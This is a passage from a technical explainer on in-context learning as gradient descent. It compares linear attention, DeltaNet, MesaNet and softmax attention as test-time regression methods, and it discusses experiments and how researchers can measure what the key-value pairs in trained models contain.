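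Trained causal transformers may avoid this limit. On regression problems with 40 examples in 16 dimensions, the constructed causal stack's error stayed above 0.1 however many layers it had. Ding and colleagues also trained 24-layer softmax transformers on the same kind of problem. When all layers shared their weights, the causal model's error was 0.19, compared with 0.0086 for a model in which all examples could attend to one another. With separate weights for each layer, the causal model's error fell to 0.016. This is far below the constructed stack's error, so the trained layers have probably learned something better than repeated plain gradient steps. One possibility is the corrected queries that von Oswald and colleagues found in causal models.

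Ding and colleagues also pretrained language models of both types. The largest model with full attention over the prompt correctly answered 39.5% of the questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its causal counterpart correctly answered 30.5%. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it, since full attention could help for many reasons unrelated to gradient descent.

### Test-time regression

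Wang and colleagues propose a framework that covers DeltaNet and attention alike, which they call test-time regression. A layer fits a function m to the pairs it has read by minimizing, at least approximately,

½ Σ_i γ_i ‖v_i − m(k_i)‖²

It then applies the function to the query. Three choices define the layer: the weights γ_i, the set of functions that m may come from, and the minimization algorithm.

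| Layer | Weights of the pairs | Functions | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | equal | linear | one batch gradient step from zero |
| Linear attention with decay | lower for older pairs | linear | one batch gradient step from zero |
| DeltaNet | equal | linear | one online gradient step per pair |
| MesaNet | lower for older pairs | linear | conjugate gradient, close to the exact solution |
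| Softmax attention | higher for keys similar to the query | constant near the query | exact solution |

The framework's first version predates MesaNet but included its predecessor, the mesa layer. MesaNet fits the framework if the objective also includes a penalty on large entries. DeltaNet's objective weights all pairs equally, but its result favors recent pairs because it makes only a single online pass.

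Softmax attention is the least obvious entry. For each query q, its output is the constant vector c that minimizes

½ Σ_i exp(k_iᵀq / √d_k) ‖v_i − c‖²

Setting the gradient to zero gives the weighted average of the values, which is what attention computes. If keys and queries have length 1, the weights depend only on the distance between key and query, and the layer is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a standard smoothing method from statistics. In the three-write example, a very sharp softmax returns 2.5 for a, the mean of its two values, and 5 for b. Least squares gives the same readings by fitting a matrix, while softmax attention keeps every key-value pair.

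The classification shows how the layers differ as regression methods, and some of its predictions are easy to test. Wang and colleagues ran several layers, without trained weights, on a simulated sequence of 256 vectors in which each vector's value was the next vector, scaled to length 1. The vectors changed quickly during the first quarter and more slowly afterwards. Linear attention, which ignores correlations between the keys, had the largest errors. Least squares stayed inaccurate after the change because it gave the old pairs full weight, while softmax attention adapted quickly.

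However, a layer's place in the table does not explain why the layer works. Linear attention fits the framework both as one batch gradient step and as the exact least-squares solution with the matrix Σ k_i k_iᵀ replaced by the identity. Both descriptions give the same outputs, so the layer's behaviour is not evidence for one over the other.

Softmax attention solves a regression by definition, because any weighted average minimizes a weighted squared error. This involves no gradient step, and the regression targets are the layer's own values, so including softmax attention in the framework is not evidence that a stack of attention layers performs gradient descent on the labels in a prompt. Wang and colleagues limit the framework to layers that use keys, values and queries for associative recall, which excludes convolutional networks, for example.

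The framework takes the key-value pairs as given, although they matter as much as the optimizer. In another of their experiments, the input lists cue-response pairs, and the model must give the right response when a cue reappears. If each key and value came from the same token, the memory would link every token only to itself. Once a short convolution took each key from the previous token, a single layer of linear attention with 64 dimensions solved the task for 64 pairs, regardless of sequence length. It failed with 128 pairs while least squares still succeeded, so the number of pairs the layer could handle depended on the optimizer.

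### A certain step with an uncertain purpose

DeltaNet takes a gradient step by design, but the step's purpose is uncertain because training decides what the keys and values mean. Trained attention is only hypothesized to take gradient steps, and their proposed purpose is to reduce the error on the task's labels.

A delta-rule update can serve different purposes depending on which tokens its key and value come from. If both describe the current token, the update links one description of that token to another. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) instead pairs the previous token's key with the current token's value, so the update reduces the error in predicting what comes next. The formula is otherwise the same.

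*Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) considers a more unusual choice, in which the values are themselves gradients. Suppose that the memory returns y = Sk, and let g be the gradient of some task loss with respect to y. If the layer stores v = −ηg, the additive write −ηg kᵀ is an exact gradient step on the task loss. The delta rule gives

S ← S(I − βkkᵀ) − βη g kᵀ

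With −ηg as the target, the delta rule takes an exact gradient step on the recall error. For the task loss, the same update combines a gradient step with forgetting along the key. The two losses can conflict. If the memory's output is already ideal for the task, g is zero, so the target is zero and the delta rule still shrinks the output towards it. With these values, linear attention's additive write performs plain gradient descent on the task loss.

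Dai and colleagues made a similar assumption about language models when they treated attention values as error signals. A designer can build a model whose values are gradients, but researchers have to check whether a trained model's values are gradients.

In the regression experiments, the purpose of the model's computation is much clearer, because researchers trained the model to predict the labels. They still have to establish which method the model uses, since Newton's method or an exact solver would serve the same purpose. The optimality proof in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* mostly settles this for a single layer of linear attention. Deeper models could implement more methods, and researchers dispute both the method and the purpose in pretrained language models.

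### Both optimizers in one model

Built-in and learned gradient descent coincide if training leads a DeltaNet to use task inputs as keys and task labels as values. The gradient step built into its architecture then becomes a step on the task.

Schnurr and colleagues used tables of labelled rows, which make this easy to learn. Their standard format puts a row's features and label in one token, while their other format puts them in separate tokens. Of the configurations they tried, short convolutions helped DeltaNet only in the second format. We would expect this if the convolution joins a row's features and label into one key-value pair, but they did not examine what the keys and values contain.

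Even with such pairs, the layer's loss differs from the task's loss. Schnurr and colleagues compared the two by freezing a trained DeltaNet's slow weights and adjusting only its states. They used gradient descent on the error in predicting the labels of 128,000 rows, backpropagating through the whole network so the states of all layers changed together. With these states, the model did better than a softmax transformer of the same size. The states produced by DeltaNet's own update rule gave poor predictions at that length.

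Much of this gap arose because the write strengths were too large for long tables, which is a fault in the optimizer rather than the loss. Another comparison suggests that the recall error is also not quite the right objective. Schnurr and colleagues trained a model in which each layer solved its own recall problem exactly, with a penalty on large states, and this model also handled long tables. But when every row could read the final state, a DeltaNet with shrinking write strengths did better.

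The causal stack got stuck because a row that reads the state immediately after a full-strength write, with its query equal to its key, gets back exactly its own label and leaves no residual for the next layer. Reading the final state may help because that state also includes the errors introduced by later writes. In the three-write example, the token for b would read 2.264 and could pass on a residual of 2.736. A second DeltaNet layer could store such residuals as its values, and the stack would then be a learned optimizer made of built-in gradient steps. It is unknown whether trained models do this.

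### What to measure in each case

Researchers can read DeltaNet's update rule from its code, so they should measure the key-value pairs. They need to know what the keys and values contain, which keys the queries resemble, and how large the write strengths are. To test whether a value carries a label, they can change only the label in the input and see whether the value changes while the key stays the same.

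Song and Chen measured how much neighbouring pairs differ, on a scale from 0 for identical pairs to 2 for opposite ones. In the ninth layer of a model with Kimi Delta Attention, the average difference was 1.08. It fell to 0.77 when they replaced the convolutions with a small attention window. Several writes in a row can then work on nearly the same association, which resembles taking repeated gradient steps on one pair. They also intervened on a single token's contribution and found cases where it helped successive writes reduce the error on an earlier pair. Testing whether that pair matters to the model would also require changing it in the state and tracing the effect through to the prediction.

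Researchers have to measure trained attention to establish that it performs a gradient descent step. In a single linear attention layer, the products of the weight matrices can show this.

Jiang and colleagues examined the product of the matrices that write to and read from the state in a Mamba layer trained on problems with four input dimensions and 50 examples. The product was close to diagonal, and the terms that would have let the label distort the input's direction had shrunk almost to zero. The state also aligned more closely with the true weights as the layer processed more examples. This alignment is weaker evidence of gradient descent, since any method that learns the function would produce it, whereas the matrix product determines the form of the update.

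In a deeper model, researchers would have to find the residuals in the activations. If the model is causal, they should compare each token's activations with the residual computed only from the examples up to that token's position. They could then change a residual and predict the effect on the next layer. In the example, with a step size of 1, adding 1 to the residual of b should raise the next layer's prediction by 1 for the input b and by 0.6, the dot product of the two keys, for the input a. A preconditioned step would give different numbers, but a single preconditioning matrix would have to account for all of them.
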